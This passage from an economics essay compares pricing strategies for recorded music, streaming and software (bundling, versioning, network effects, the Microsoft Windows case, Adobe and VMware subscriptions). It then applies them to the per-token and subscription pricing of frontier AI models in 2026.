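| $4 | $10 | $8 |

The break-even cost is $3 because that is what each buyer would pay for the album they want less. At a cost of $4, the bundle gives each buyer an album that costs the label $1 more than the buyer would pay for it.

Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson showed in *Bundling Information Goods* that the advantage of bundling can grow with the size of the bundle. Suppose a listener's value for each of 100 songs is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1, independent of the other songs. If the songs are sold separately, the best price is 50 cents each, and the average listener buys half of them and pays $25.

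The average listener values the 100 songs at $50 in total. Most listeners are close to that average, with a standard deviation of about $2.89, because high values for some songs offset low values for others. At $45 for all 100 songs, about 96 per cent of listeners buy, and the seller earns about $43 per listener instead of $25. With 1,000 songs, a price of $480 would bring in about $473 per listener out of a possible $500. Under these conditions, the seller's revenue approaches the full value of the songs as their number grows.

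Bakos and Brynjolfsson found that bundling works best when marginal costs are very low, when demand for one item is only weakly correlated with demand for another, and when buyers value the items at similar amounts. Music does not fully meet the second condition, because some people care more about music than others or have more to spend on it. If buyer A valued each of two albums at $9 and buyer B valued each at $3, the seller would earn at most $18, whether it sold the albums together or separately.

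In the Wharton survey, the average correlation between what students would pay for one song and for another was 0.37 in 2008 and 0.25 in 2009. Selling all 50 songs for one price raised revenue over the best single song price by 17 per cent in the first sample and 29 per cent in the second, compared with 3 per cent from pricing each song separately. None of the schemes that offered everyone the same choices captured more than 40 per cent of the songs' value. In the 2008 sample, bundles of five songs produced more than half the gain from selling all 50 together.

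These calculations have to use the seller's own marginal cost. A shop that owes the record company 70 cents a song cannot offer unlimited downloads for a flat fee, because a customer who takes 50 songs costs it $35. Streaming services mostly pay rights holders a share of revenue instead. An extra play changes how rights holders divide the money but does not usually add to the total, so it costs the service almost nothing. Record companies made the flat monthly fee possible by agreeing to these contracts. AI companies that sell flat monthly plans cannot get the same result by contract alone, because every answer uses chip time.

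### What streaming replaced

Downloads never came close to making up for the fall in CD sales. Download sales peaked at $4.2 billion in 2012, by which time annual physical sales had fallen by more than $15 billion. Record companies then had to decide whether to let subscription services undercut downloads as well.

Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel (2015), in *As Streaming Reaches Flood Stage, Does It Stimulate or Depress Music Sales?*, compared weekly streaming on Spotify with track sales and piracy across countries. They estimated that every 137 streams displaced one track sale. At 0.7 cents a stream, rights holders earned about 96 cents from those streams, compared with 82 cents from a track sale. Streaming also reduced piracy, from which rights holders had earned nothing. Aguiar and Waldfogel concluded that streaming was roughly neutral for the industry's revenue.

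That was an early result, from a period when many listeners were still switching from downloads to streaming. Streaming revenue grew from $1.8 billion in 2014 to more than $22 billion, while download revenue was only $3.8 billion in 2014. Even if streaming had eliminated all the download and physical sales that remained in 2014, the industry's total revenue would have risen. The subscription probably worked because it was easier to use than piracy, and because it cost little more for someone who wanted 5,000 songs than for someone who wanted 50.

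### Spotify's price

Spotify, the largest music streaming service, opened in the United States in July 2011 at $9.99 a month for a full individual subscription and kept that price for 12 years. Shukla (2026), in *How Much Did A Spotify Subscription Cost In 2016 Vs. 2026?*, lists the changes since, and Boles (2026), in *Spotify Premium price by country in 2026*, found the US price still at $12.99 on 30 November 2026. The last column adjusts for inflation. Its first figure is from Shukla, and the others are approximations based on the US consumer price index.

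| Date | Monthly price | In late-2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | $9.99 | $14.90 |
| June 2023 | $9.99 | $11.00 |
| July 2023 | $10.99 | $12.10 |
| July 2024 | $11.99 | $12.80 |
| January 2026 | $12.99 | $13.50 |
| November 2026 | $12.99 | $12.99 |

Spotify's long price freeze amounted to a cut of about a quarter after inflation. Since then, Spotify has raised the price by 30 per cent, while consumer prices have risen by about 10 per cent. Individual subscribers still pay about 13 per cent less in real terms than in 2011. The family plan, by contrast, has risen slightly faster than inflation, from $14.99 in 2016 to $21.99 now.

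Spotify has kept growing despite its price increases. It had 306 million paying subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, 9 per cent more than a year earlier (Cobb, 2026, *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%*). This figure is worldwide, so it does not show how many Americans left after the January increase, and Spotify might have grown faster without that increase.

Competitors raised their prices too. Apple Music raised its prices in July 2026, for the first time in four years (Svetlik, *Apple Music follows Spotify and Tidal by raising its prices*, 2026). YouTube raised the US price of its music plan in June (Tech Times, *YouTube Premium's June 2026 Price Hike Raises Subscription Costs for Several Plans*, 2026). Each service therefore risked losing fewer customers than if it had raised its price alone.

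Spotify also charges different people different prices. American students pay $6.99 a month, and an individual plan in India costs 139 rupees, less than $2. Spotify earned €4.487 billion from subscriptions in the third quarter, or about €4.90 a month per subscriber, compared with the €12.99 price of an individual plan in Germany. Another 499 million people used the free version with advertising, which brought in about €0.32 a month per user. The free version gives people who will not pay an alternative to piracy, and some of them subscribe later.

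### Dividing the subscription

*Spotify Q3 2026* (Houghton, 2026) reports revenue of €4.969 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and a gross margin of 33.0 per cent. The direct cost of the service, mostly payments to rights holders, was therefore about €3.3 billion, which left Spotify about €1.6 billion before its other expenses. The gross margin was 34.5 per cent on subscriptions and 18.7 per cent on the free version (杨, 2026, *Spotify 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 5.18 亿欧元*). Marketing, research and administration took another €967 million, leaving an operating profit of about 14 per cent of revenue.

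Based on its gross margin on subscriptions, Spotify keeps about $4.50 of a $12.99 American subscription and pays out about $8.50, mostly to rights holders. The rest of the payout covers costs such as card fees and delivering the music. Spotify says on its royalties website, Loud & Clear, that it pays rights holders roughly two thirds of its music revenue. A British parliamentary committee examining streaming in 2021 put the typical split at about 55 per cent for the recording, 15 per cent for the underlying song and 30 per cent for the service.

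A bundle makes it hard to tell how much revenue each song earned, a problem that *The Challenge of Revenue Sharing with Bundled Pricing* identifies as the main drawback of bundling. Streaming services usually pool the money for recordings and divide it in proportion to plays. A company whose recordings account for 30 per cent of plays gets about 30 per cent of the pool, whether or not anyone subscribed because of those recordings.

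According to IFPI, the three biggest record companies paid artists 35.5 per cent of their revenue in 2024, up from 31.0 per cent in 2016. Record companies also spent $8.1 billion in 2024 on marketing and on finding and developing artists, so a large share of their streaming revenue is not profit.

### Same songs, same price

For years the main streaming services in the UK offered nearly the same songs for the same £9.99 a month. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, estimated in its *Music and streaming market study final report* (2022) that the real price of individual plans fell by more than 20 per cent between 2009 and 2021, because prices did not keep up with inflation.

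Subscribers expect to find every popular song, so a service without one large record company's recordings would lose many customers. According to the CMA, each service therefore needs licences from all the largest companies and cannot get better terms from one by threatening to switch to another. Those companies earn more by licensing every major service than by giving one an exclusive, so the services' catalogues are almost identical.

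Contracts with the record companies limit how far the services can undercut one another. Without those limits, the services might have competed as in Bertrand's model, since they all sell the same songs. A service that pays out two thirds of its revenue keeps $3.33 of a $9.99 subscription. Licences also commonly include a minimum payment per subscriber, which a service cannot reduce without the record companies' agreement. If the minimum were $6, a service that cut its price to $6.99 would keep 99 cents per subscriber and would need more than three times as many subscribers to earn the same amount.

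The CMA nevertheless decided against a full market investigation. Its initial view, published in July 2022, was that sustained excessive profits did not explain why many artists earned so little. That makes it hard to describe the record companies as monopolists who could charge what they liked. They had the strongest position in the market, but listeners could always go back to copying, so subscription prices had to stay low enough to prevent that.

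Record companies still hold most of the pricing power over recorded music. They receive most of the money and can refuse to license a new product. IFPI describes exclusive rights as "backed by the power of refusal". *Spotify could make Premium subscribers pay $5 more a month* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Spotify was considering an extra charge of $4 to $5 a month for a tool to remix songs with AI, but still needed agreements with the major labels. Spotify has gained some ground. Its gross margin rose from about 26 per cent in 2023 to 31.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and 33.0 per cent a year later, though its move into podcasts and audiobooks accounts for some of the increase.

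The large record companies avoided a price war mainly because a streaming service needs all their catalogues. An AI customer often needs only one model, so AI labs compete with one another much more directly than record companies do.

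## Software: licence terms, product versions and switching costs

Software resembles AI more than music or ebooks do, because a customer usually needs only one spreadsheet or one operating system. Copyright stops rivals from selling the same program but not from writing a similar one, so software companies have also protected their prices with licence terms, cheaper versions and the difficulty of switching to another product.

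### How software became a product

Many computer makers once included programs with their machines, and most users wrote their own, which left little software for anyone to sell (Computer History Museum, *Software Becomes a Product*). According to ACS, the Australian Computer Society, IBM decided to end this arrangement in December 1968. IBM dominated the market for large computers and hoped to head off an antitrust suit from the US Justice Department, but the department sued in January 1969. In June, IBM announced that it would charge for software separately, and the change took effect on January 1, 1970 (Employbl, *January 1, 1970*). Grad (2002), who recalled the debate inside IBM, noted that many people see the decision as pivotal for the business software industry.

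Customers had been paying for the "free" software through the price of the hardware, so some expected the hardware to become much cheaper. Watts Humphrey, who managed programming at IBM, told InformIT that people were predicting a cut of 40 per cent, which he considered nonsense. IBM cut its hardware prices by about 3 per cent and could now charge for new programs as well.

### What to charge for

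Once software had a price, sellers had to decide what unit to charge for. Software Memories' *Software delivery and pricing* (2013) recounts that payroll processors such as ADP were already charging per unit of work, such as a pay cheque, before IBM's mainframes took over business computing. Later sellers charged by the machine, processor, user or month.

The seller's choice of unit matters because a customer's hardware, staff and workload change over time. Suppose a company runs an order-handling program on four servers, each with two 10-core processors (a core is the part of a processor that does the computing). The program has 200 users and handles 1 million orders a year. At the prices below, the company pays $100,000 a year whichever unit the seller picks. It then replaces its servers with two larger ones, each with two 32-core processors, and automates much of the work, so that 50 employees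 handle 2 million orders a year.

| Unit | Annual price per unit | Bill before | Bill after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | $25,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Processor | $12,500 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Core | $1,250 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| User | $500 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Order | $0.10 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The seller's costs are much the same in every row. The company probably gets more value from the program than before, but a seller that charges by the user would lose three quarters of its revenue. For similar reasons, Microsoft began charging by the core for its SQL Server database in 2012, after chipmakers started putting more cores into each processor. AI laboratories that bill by the token charge for use, as the payroll processors did.

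Sellers also choose between a perpetual licence, which lets the customer use one version forever, and a subscription. Software does not wear out, so a company that sells perpetual licences competes with the copies its customers already own. Suppose a program costs $600 and each upgrade costs $200. Over ten years, a customer who upgrades every two years pays $1,400, while a customer who never upgrades pays $600. With a subscription at $20 a month, both pay $2,400. A subscription can also attract people who would not pay $600, such as someone who needs the program for three months.

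### Why the cheap version has to be worse

Suppose a design program costs nothing to copy, and 100 firms would each pay $600 for it while 150 households would each pay $200. The seller earns $60,000 if it charges $600 and sells only to the firms, or $50,000 if it charges $200 and sells to everyone. As with Quicken, the personal-finance program, the seller would earn more by charging the two groups different prices, but it cannot easily tell them apart.

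The seller can instead offer a cheap version without some of the features firms need, but it then has to price the full version low enough that firms still prefer it. If the cheap version costs $150 and is worth $250 to a firm, the firm gains $100 by buying it. The full version has to leave the firm at least as well off, so if it is worth $600 to the firm, its price cannot exceed $500.

| Cheap version | Worth to a household (and its price) | Worth to a firm | Highest price for full version | Revenue |
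|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | $600 | $60,000 |
| Identical to the full version | $200 | $600 | $200 | $50,000 |
| Slightly worse | $180 | $400 | $380 | $65,000 |
| Much worse | $150 | $250 | $500 | $72,500 |
| Nearly useless | $100 | $150 | $550 | $70,000 |

The seller does best with a cheap version that is much worse than the full one, even though both cost the same to supply. If the seller removes too much from the cheap version, households will pay so little for it that revenue falls again.

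*Damaged Goods*, a 1996 paper by Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee, studies companies that spend extra money to make a product worse. IBM's LaserPrinter E printed five pages a minute instead of ten because IBM had added components that made it wait. Intel's 486SX processor was a 486DX with its floating-point unit disabled. Deneckere and McAfee showed that selling a damaged version can leave everyone at least as well off. In the example above, the firms pay $500 instead of $600, the seller earns $12,500 more, and the households get a program they would otherwise have gone without. But this depends on what the seller would have done otherwise. With 250 households instead of 150, a seller with only one version would have charged everyone $200, and adding the cheap version would raise the price for each firm to $500.

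Varian's software example was Windows NT. In 1996 Microsoft sold a workstation edition for about $260 and a server edition for $730 or more, although the publisher O'Reilly found that they were nearly the same program. Microsoft later sold Windows 7 Home Premium for $199.99, Professional for $299.99 and Ultimate for $319.99. *Versioning at Microsoft* calls this "Goldilocks" versioning, because many buyers avoid the extremes and choose the middle option. AI laboratories also sell better and worse models, but a smaller model usually costs less to run, so versioning explains only part of the price difference.

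### Switching costs and network effects

If a rival sells a spreadsheet for $100, and switching would cost a customer $250 in retraining and file conversion, the existing seller can charge up to about $350 before the customer gains by leaving. New customers face no such cost, so sellers often compete hard for them and may even lose money on the first sale because they expect to earn it back later.

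A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as other people use it. For example, spreadsheet users can swap files with colleagues who have the same program. Operating systems also have an indirect network effect, because developers write applications for the systems with the most users, and users choose the systems with the most applications. The D.C. Circuit (2001), a federal appeals court, called this the "applications barrier to entry" in its ruling on the antitrust case against Microsoft. Windows had more than 70,000 applications, while IBM's rival system OS/2 had about 2,500 at its peak. A customer willing to bear the cost of switching to OS/2 would still have had far fewer applications to choose from.

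Other things being equal, stronger network effects should allow higher prices, according to *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*. Kemerer and Brynjolfsson's *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software* tested this on spreadsheets sold between 1987 and 1992, using a hedonic model, a regression that estimates how much each feature of a product adds to its price. Programs with the same menus as Lotus 1-2-3, then the leading spreadsheet, cost 46 per cent more on average than otherwise similar ones. On that estimate, a $300 program would sell for about $438 if it had the Lotus menus, which let people who knew Lotus use it without retraining. A 1 per cent larger installed base (the number of copies already in use) went with a price about 0.75 per cent higher. An earlier version of the study put the difference at $3.94.

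The installed-base estimate may be too high. People may have bought the popular spreadsheets because they were better in ways the model did not include, in which case the estimate partly reflects quality rather than the number of users. The menu estimate is less prone to this problem because it is easy to see whether a program has the Lotus menus.

Lotus sued Borland for offering Lotus's menu commands in its Quattro spreadsheets, but an appeals court ruled in 1995 that copyright did not protect the commands. The Supreme Court split evenly the following year, which left the ruling in place. An installed base gives its owner much less pricing power if rivals can make compatible products.

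### Why was Windows so cheap?

In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, accusing it of illegally protecting its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. Windows had more than 95 per cent of that market, yet Microsoft charged computer makers about $50 to $70 a copy. Richard Schmalensee, an MIT economist who testified for Microsoft, calculated that a monopolist interested in short-run profit would have charged more than $1,800, and argued that Microsoft therefore could not be a monopolist.

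His calculation is an application of Lerner's rule. Call the price of the computer without Windows h and the price of Windows w. Call the later income Microsoft earns from the same buyer, mostly from applications such as Office, a. The elasticity of demand for PCs is e, and another copy of Windows costs nothing. If Microsoft adds $1 to the price of Windows, it gains $1 on each PC sold, but the price of the whole computer rises from h + w by $1, so it loses a share of sales equal to e/(h + w). Each lost sale costs it w + a. The gain and loss are equal when

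w = (h − e × a)/(e − 1)

The table applies this formula to the inputs that the U.S. Department of Justice described in its post-trial response. Franklin Fisher, another MIT economist, testified for the government. Schmalensee's answer implies the $160 of later income in his June row.

| Testimony in 1999 | Price of the PC | Elasticity | Later income | Price from the formula | Price the economist gave |
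|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmalensee, January | $2,000 | 2 | $100 | $1,800 | More than $1,800 |
| Schmalensee, June | $1,800 | 2 | $160 | $1,480 | $1,480 |
| Fisher, June | $1,000 | 4 | $160 | $120 | $65 |
| Fisher, June | $1,000 | 5 | $160 | $50 | $40 |

Fisher's answers are somewhat lower than the formula gives with these rounded inputs, but still close to the actual price. A $1 price increase shows why his answers and Schmalensee's differ so much. With Schmalensee's January inputs and Windows at $50, Microsoft would lose about 0.1 per cent of its sales, each worth $150, or 15 cents for every dollar gained. With Fisher's inputs and Windows at $65, it would lose about 0.4 per cent of its sales, each worth $225, or 90 cents for every dollar gained.

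Neither economist had good evidence for the elasticity he used. Schmalensee said in a deposition that anything from one to five or six was plausible, then later called four "totally implausible" without having made his own estimate. Later estimates from home PC sales in the G7 countries between 1995 and 1999 pointed to a low elasticity, which supports his view that the price that would have maximized short-run profit was well above what Microsoft charged. He also agreed at trial that Microsoft could have raised its short-run profit by charging 10 to 20 per cent more, and the two sides disagreed mainly about why it did not.

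Schmalensee argued that Microsoft kept the price low to discourage future rivals. The government replied that a company thinking of entering the market would care about the price after it entered, not the price before. Microsoft could make another copy for nothing, so it could charge a high price until a rival arrived and then cut it.

*Potential Competition and the Prices of Network Goods* (Hall, Royer and Van Audenrode, 2003) offers an answer to that objection. The more copies Microsoft sells today, the more people will know its software tomorrow, and the harder it will be for a rival to win them over. Microsoft cannot get the same benefit by waiting to cut its price. The paper models a combined price for Windows and Office, counting Office only for the share of Windows buyers who also bought it. In the model, Microsoft would charge $354 without any threat of entry and $143 to keep out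 a rival, which is about what it actually charged in 2002. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper assumes that a rival would need $38 billion to enter, a figure derived from the rival's expected revenue at Microsoft's actual prices. Robert Hall had also been an expert witness for Microsoft. Even so, the model gives a good reason for a seller with network effects to hold its price down, and even the $354 price is far below $1,800.

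Piracy was another possible reason. A 1996 presentation to Microsoft's executives called it the main competition for the company's operating systems. But someone who buys a PC with Windows already installed has little use for a pirated copy, and Microsoft charged computer makers more if they sold many PCs without an operating system. So piracy probably had little effect on the price of Windows on new PCs, though it may have mattered more for upgrades.

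The government argued that Microsoft gave up some income from Windows because a lower price would lead to more PCs, and so more customers for Office and future upgrades. Microsoft also accepted lower prices in return for restrictions on computer makers. It offered IBM discounts for promoting Windows 95 and reducing support for OS/2, IBM's own operating system. If IBM had accepted, Microsoft's annual income from selling it Windows would have fallen by between $40 million and $48 million.

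Economists were still arguing about the price of Windows when *Microsoft's Pricing of Windows* (Werden, 2001) replied to Schmalensee and his colleagues. The trial court found that it could not work out the short-run profit-maximizing price with any confidence, but in 2001 the D.C. Circuit upheld its finding that Microsoft had monopoly power. The appeals court held that a low price did not disprove this, and noted that Microsoft had set the price of Windows without considering what its rivals charged. Microsoft used its power more openly on upgrades. In November 1997, a Microsoft study found that the company could charge $49 for the Windows 98 upgrade but that $89 would bring in the most revenue, and Microsoft chose $89.

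The government's explanation is the most convincing because it does not assume that Microsoft feared any particular rival. Hall's model may also be right, since selling more copies would have helped Microsoft in both ways. Under either explanation, the low price of Windows is poor evidence that Microsoft lacked pricing power.

### Falling prices for better software

Software prices, adjusted for improvements in quality, fell quickly in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Hedonic Price Indexes for Personal Computer Operating Systems and Productivity Suites*, White, Abel and colleagues used prices that shops advertised in *PC World* between 1984 and 2000. They found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 15 to 18 per cent a year for operating systems, and generally by 13 to 16 per cent a year for office suites. At 15 per cent a year, a price falls by about 93 per cent in 16 years. Kemerer and Brynjolfsson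 found that the sticker prices of spreadsheets rose slightly between 1987 and 1992, while their quality-adjusted prices fell by 16 per cent a year.

Jaison Abel, Ernst Berndt and Alan White later studied Microsoft's prices from 1993 to 2001 and found that they fell much more slowly, by about 4 per cent a year. They tracked the price of each product over time, a method that captures price cuts but mostly misses improvements in new versions.

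*Summary of Written Testimony of Microsoft Witness Professor Richard L.Schmalensee* (Webster, 1999) reports that Schmalensee cited the fall in quality-adjusted prices in Microsoft's defence. But a company with no serious rival still has reason to improve its software, because its customers already own the previous version and will not pay for a new one unless it is better. Microsoft added features to Windows for years while charging about the same price.

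### When the price fell to zero

Netscape's web browser, Navigator, was an immediate success when it came out in late 1994, and businesses paid about $49 a copy for it. Some estimates put its share of browser use at 80 per cent in 1995 and early 1996, according to *U.S. v. Microsoft* (Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee, 2005), whose authors had all consulted for Microsoft. In August 1995 Microsoft released Windows 95 with its own browser, Internet Explorer, for which it charged nothing. Netscape made Navigator free in January 1998.

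Microsoft had considered charging for its browser. The trial documents collected by the U.S. Department of Justice include an employee's comment that "We shouldn't give our stuff away", and a note that charging would hurt the browser's market share. Microsoft put market share first because Navigator threatened Windows. If developers could write applications that ran inside a browser, users could choose another operating system. Microsoft could afford to give its browser away because it earned its money from Windows and Office, while Netscape had no comparable product.

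Browsers have been free to users ever since, but they are still valuable to the companies that make them. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Amazon similarly sold ebooks at a loss to bring in customers who would buy other things.

### What free software did to paid software

Free software is software that anyone may copy and modify, and most of it costs nothing. The best-known example is Linux, an operating system that volunteers began writing in 1991. Linux did not drive the price of Windows to zero. Windows kept almost the whole desktop market because Linux lacked the applications people wanted. In 1999 the head of Red Hat, which sold a version of Linux, said that it would realistically take 20 years to become a viable competitor to Windows on desktops. That was optimistic, since Windows still runs on most desktop computers.

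Free software did better where customers had technical staff and needed fewer applications. Linux now runs most cloud servers and, through Google's Android, most smartphones. Paid software survived on servers too. In the late 1990s Microsoft's share of the server market grew substantially from 20 per cent, even though Linux was free. A central question in the European Union's case against Microsoft was whether it had achieved this by making Windows PCs work less well with other companies' servers. Genakos, Kühn and Van Reenen, two of whom had been consultants to Microsoft's rival Sun, studied the same question. Red Hat built a large business selling support for software that customers could download for free, and IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019.

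### Adobe and VMware

Adobe announced in May 2013 that it would sell future versions of Photoshop and its other design programs only by subscription. The full set had cost $2,599 to buy, and now cost $49.99 a month with a one-year commitment. A new customer could subscribe for more than four years before paying more than the old purchase price. But a customer who already owned Photoshop and bought a $199 upgrade every 18 months had been spending about $133 a year, and a subscription to a single program cost $240 a year.

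Adobe's revenue fell from $4.4 billion in 2012 to $4.1 billion in 2013, because small monthly payments were replacing large single ones. Revenue reached $23.8 billion in 2025, though part of that growth came from other products and new customers. In 2025 Adobe raised the full plan in North America to $69.99 a month, 40 per cent more than in 2013, which was about the same as the rise in consumer prices. Adobe therefore gained less from raising the monthly price than from ending customers' option to skip upgrades. People with years of Photoshop files and skills could not easily switch to other software. Adobe also charged many customers a fee for cancelling during their first year, equal to half of their remaining payments. The US government sued Adobe in June 2024, accusing it of hiding the fee.

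VMware, whose software lets one physical server run many virtual ones, raised its prices much more abruptly. The chipmaker Broadcom bought the company in November 2023, and within weeks it stopped selling perpetual licences and switched to subscriptions priced per core, with a minimum of 16 cores per processor. It also combined about 160 products into a few bundles, so customers who wanted only one or two had to pay for many more.

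In a 2024 lawsuit over VMware support, the American telecoms company AT&T complained that Broadcom had proposed a price increase of 1,050 per cent. AT&T was running about 75,000 virtual machines on VMware, and one of its executives estimated that moving them would cost $40 million to $50 million. The midpoint, spread over five years, is $9 million a year, so AT&T would save money by leaving if the new contract cost over $9 million a year more than the alternative. Free alternatives existed, so the cost of moving did more than rivals' prices to limit what Broadcom could charge. The two companies settled in late 2024 without disclosing the terms.

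The strategy raised revenue quickly. Broadcom's software division, which also sells mainframe and security software, increased its revenue from $21.5 billion in the 2024 financial year to $27 billion in 2025. By late 2025 more than 90 per cent of VMware's 10,000 largest customers had bought the main bundle. With most of the switch complete, growth slowed, and the division's revenue in the quarter ending 1 February 2026 was only 1 per cent higher than a year earlier. The British supermarket chain Tesco sued Broadcom for at least £100 million in 2025, and a group of European cloud companies asked an EU court to annul the approval of the takeover.

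It is too early to say how many customers Broadcom will lose. Moving thousands of virtual machines can take years, and many companies signed multi-year contracts in 2024 because they had no time to prepare an alternative. They have had time since, and those that signed for three years have until 2027 to decide whether to stay.

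## How frontier models are priced and how prices have moved

Most AI labs sell the same models in two ways. Developers and businesses pay by the token for API access, which lets their own programs send requests to the model. Individuals and office teams mostly pay for a monthly subscription with a usage limit. Both API and subscription prices changed a lot during 2026.

### What is on a price list

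A developer's bill depends mainly on prices quoted per million tokens. When OpenAI released its top model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it charged $10 for input, the text a customer sends, and $50 for output, the text the model writes. Input is cheaper because a model can read a long passage in one pass but has to write its answer one token at a time. Among the models that Demirer and colleagues studied, the median output price was three times the input price, and the ratio was higher for more capable models. Many models also work through a problem in writing before they answer, and laboratories usually bill this text as output.

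The third price is for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. The laboratory reuses stored results from the earlier computation, so it charges much less. The price for Astra was $1.

Each lab sells several tiers of model. OpenAI's are Astra, Sol and Luna, from most capable to cheapest, and Anthropic's are Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. In September OpenAI charged 10 cents for input to GPT-6 Luna, a hundredth of Astra's input price.

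Customers can also pay more for speed or less for waiting. In November Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 at $16 for input and $80 for output, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a Japanese list of official price changes. That is 60 per cent more than the standard price of the previous version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic also charges 10 per cent extra to run its newer models only in the United States. In 2024 OpenAI introduced a batch service that returned results within a day for half the usual price, and Anthropic soon copied it. These are versions of a product, like the two editions of Windows NT, although faster answers may also cost more to supply.

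Anthropic's most expensive individual subscriptions cost $100 and $200 a month, and OpenAI's cost $100, $200 and $500. Both companies limit how much subscribers can use, and they can change the limits without changing the price. In late October, for example, OpenAI doubled the allowance for its coding tools on the $100 and $500 plans and abandoned a planned cut to the allowance on the $200 plan. The doubling halved the price per unit of use for subscribers who had been reaching the limit.

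Large customers often negotiate their own contracts. They commit to spending, say, $10 million a year and get a discount or reserved computing capacity in return. These terms are usually private, but the biggest buyers probably pay less than the list price.

### The bill for a long coding session

A coding agent is a program that uses a model to write, run and correct code with little supervision. Each time the agent calls the model, it sends the whole conversation again, including the files it has opened and the results of its tests. Doubling the length of a session therefore roughly quadruples the total amount of text the model processes.

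OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.1 quadrillion tokens that passed through its platform between December 2025 and November 2026. In October, agents averaged 112 turns per conversation and 86,200 tokens per request, and about 99 per cent of those tokens were input. Multiplying these averages gives a session of roughly 9.65 million tokens. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, reckoned that coding agents find 90 to 100 per cent of their input in the cache. At about 95 per cent, the session would cost this much on two successive versions of Anthropic's top model:

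| | Tokens | Fable 5 (June) | Fable 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 450,000 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| Cached input | 9,100,000 | $9.10 | $2.28 |
| Output | 100,000 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Total | | $18.60 | $11.78 |

Anthropic charged the same main prices in both cases, $10 for input and $50 for output. It reduced only the price of cached input, from $1 to 25 cents, and the bill fell by 37 per cent. If Anthropic had charged the full input price for everything the model reread, the session would have cost about $100.

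Woolf put cached input at 96 to 99 per cent of what coding agents spend, and estimated that the price cut made Fable 70 to 75 per cent cheaper to use. That figure seems right as a share of tokens but too high as a share of spending. Output is about 1 per cent of an agent's tokens, but on Fable 5 each output token cost 50 times as much as a cached one. Even if output were only half a per cent of tokens and 99 per cent of input came from the cache, cached tokens would make up about three quarters of the Fable 5 bill, and the price cut would lower the bill by about 55 per cent.

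### Menus and two-part prices

*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin, 2025) sets out a theory of how a monopolist should price a language model. Customers differ in how many tasks they have and how much they gain from better answers, and the seller cannot see these differences. The theory combines them into a single scale, from light to heavy users. The most profitable scheme is then a menu of two-part prices, each with a fixed fee and a price per token, from which customers choose.

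A small example shows why. Suppose that a million tokens cost the seller $2 to supply. At a price of $p per million, a light user buys 16 − p million tokens a month and a heavy user buys 20 − p million. If the seller can charge only by the token, its best price is $10. The light user buys 6 million tokens, the heavy user buys 10 million, and the seller makes a profit of $128. With a menu it can make $204:

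| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per million tokens | Tokens bought | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $50 | $6 | 10 million | $90 |
| Heavy | $114 | $2 | 18 million | $114 |

The heavy user pays a large fee and then buys tokens at cost. The seller could also sell tokens to the light user at cost and raise the light plan's fee to $98, which would earn it $8 more from the light user. But the heavy user would then switch to the light plan unless the seller cut the heavy plan's fee to $98 too, which would lose it $16. The seller therefore makes the light plan worse on purpose, as software companies did with their cheap versions.

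Most of the gain comes from charging a fee at all. A single plan for everyone, with a fee of $72 and a token price of $4, would earn $200.

Laboratories' subscriptions look much like the pricing this theory describes, with rising fees and a price of zero for each extra token until the subscriber reaches the limit. At Anthropic's API prices for Claude Opus 5.5, about 36 sessions a month like the one above would cost $200, so someone on a $200 plan saves money by running more than that, if the limits allow it. Contracts with committed spending also give heavy users a lower price per token.

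API price lists fit the theory less well. A developer usually pays no fee, and pays the same list price for the thousandth million tokens as for the first. Competition may be the reason. If a rival in the example sold tokens for $2 with no fee, neither user would pay $50 or $114 to join a plan. A reseller could also easily buy one heavy plan and share it among many light users, unless the laboratory could stop it. The theory explains how a laboratory would like to set its prices, but it assumes the laboratory has pricing power.

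### How fast prices have fallen

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) uses 62 prices from 2020 to early 2026 to estimate how quickly models become cheaper. Du divided the models into three tiers and fitted the curve P(t) = P₀e^(−λt) to each, where P₀ is the starting price, t is the time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The half-life, the time the price takes to halve, is ln 2/λ. The last column is the share of price variation that the curve accounts for.

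| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19 per cent |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31 per cent |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 3 per cent |

The flagship curve explains almost none of the variation in prices, so Du concluded that the top models had no steady downward trend. That seems right, but the other two half-lives are not reliable either. Their curves fit poorly, and sorting models by price hides some of the decline, because a model that becomes much cheaper moves into a different tier. The sorting is also inconsistent: Du classes GPT-4 as a flagship but uses its $30 price as the start of the middle tier's decline, and the middle curve starts at $61, far above the tier's $5 limit.

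Demirer and colleagues measured how much it costs to buy a given level of quality. They collected prices for several hundred models listed on OpenRouter from July 2023 and matched them to the Intelligence Index, a score that the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from eight benchmarks. They then tracked the price of the cheapest model available in each range of scores. The price of matching GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, halving roughly every ten weeks.

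That estimate depends on the cheapest model in each range, so one very cheap model with a score that overstates its ability can change it a lot. Developers can also train models to do well on benchmarks. But even if the true figure were 100, the price would have halved about every 16 weeks, much faster than in Du's estimates.

The same study found that the average price people actually paid stayed about the same during 2025, at around $1 for input and between $2 and $4 for output. As models improved, customers bought better ones for the same money, much as spreadsheet buyers did around 1990.

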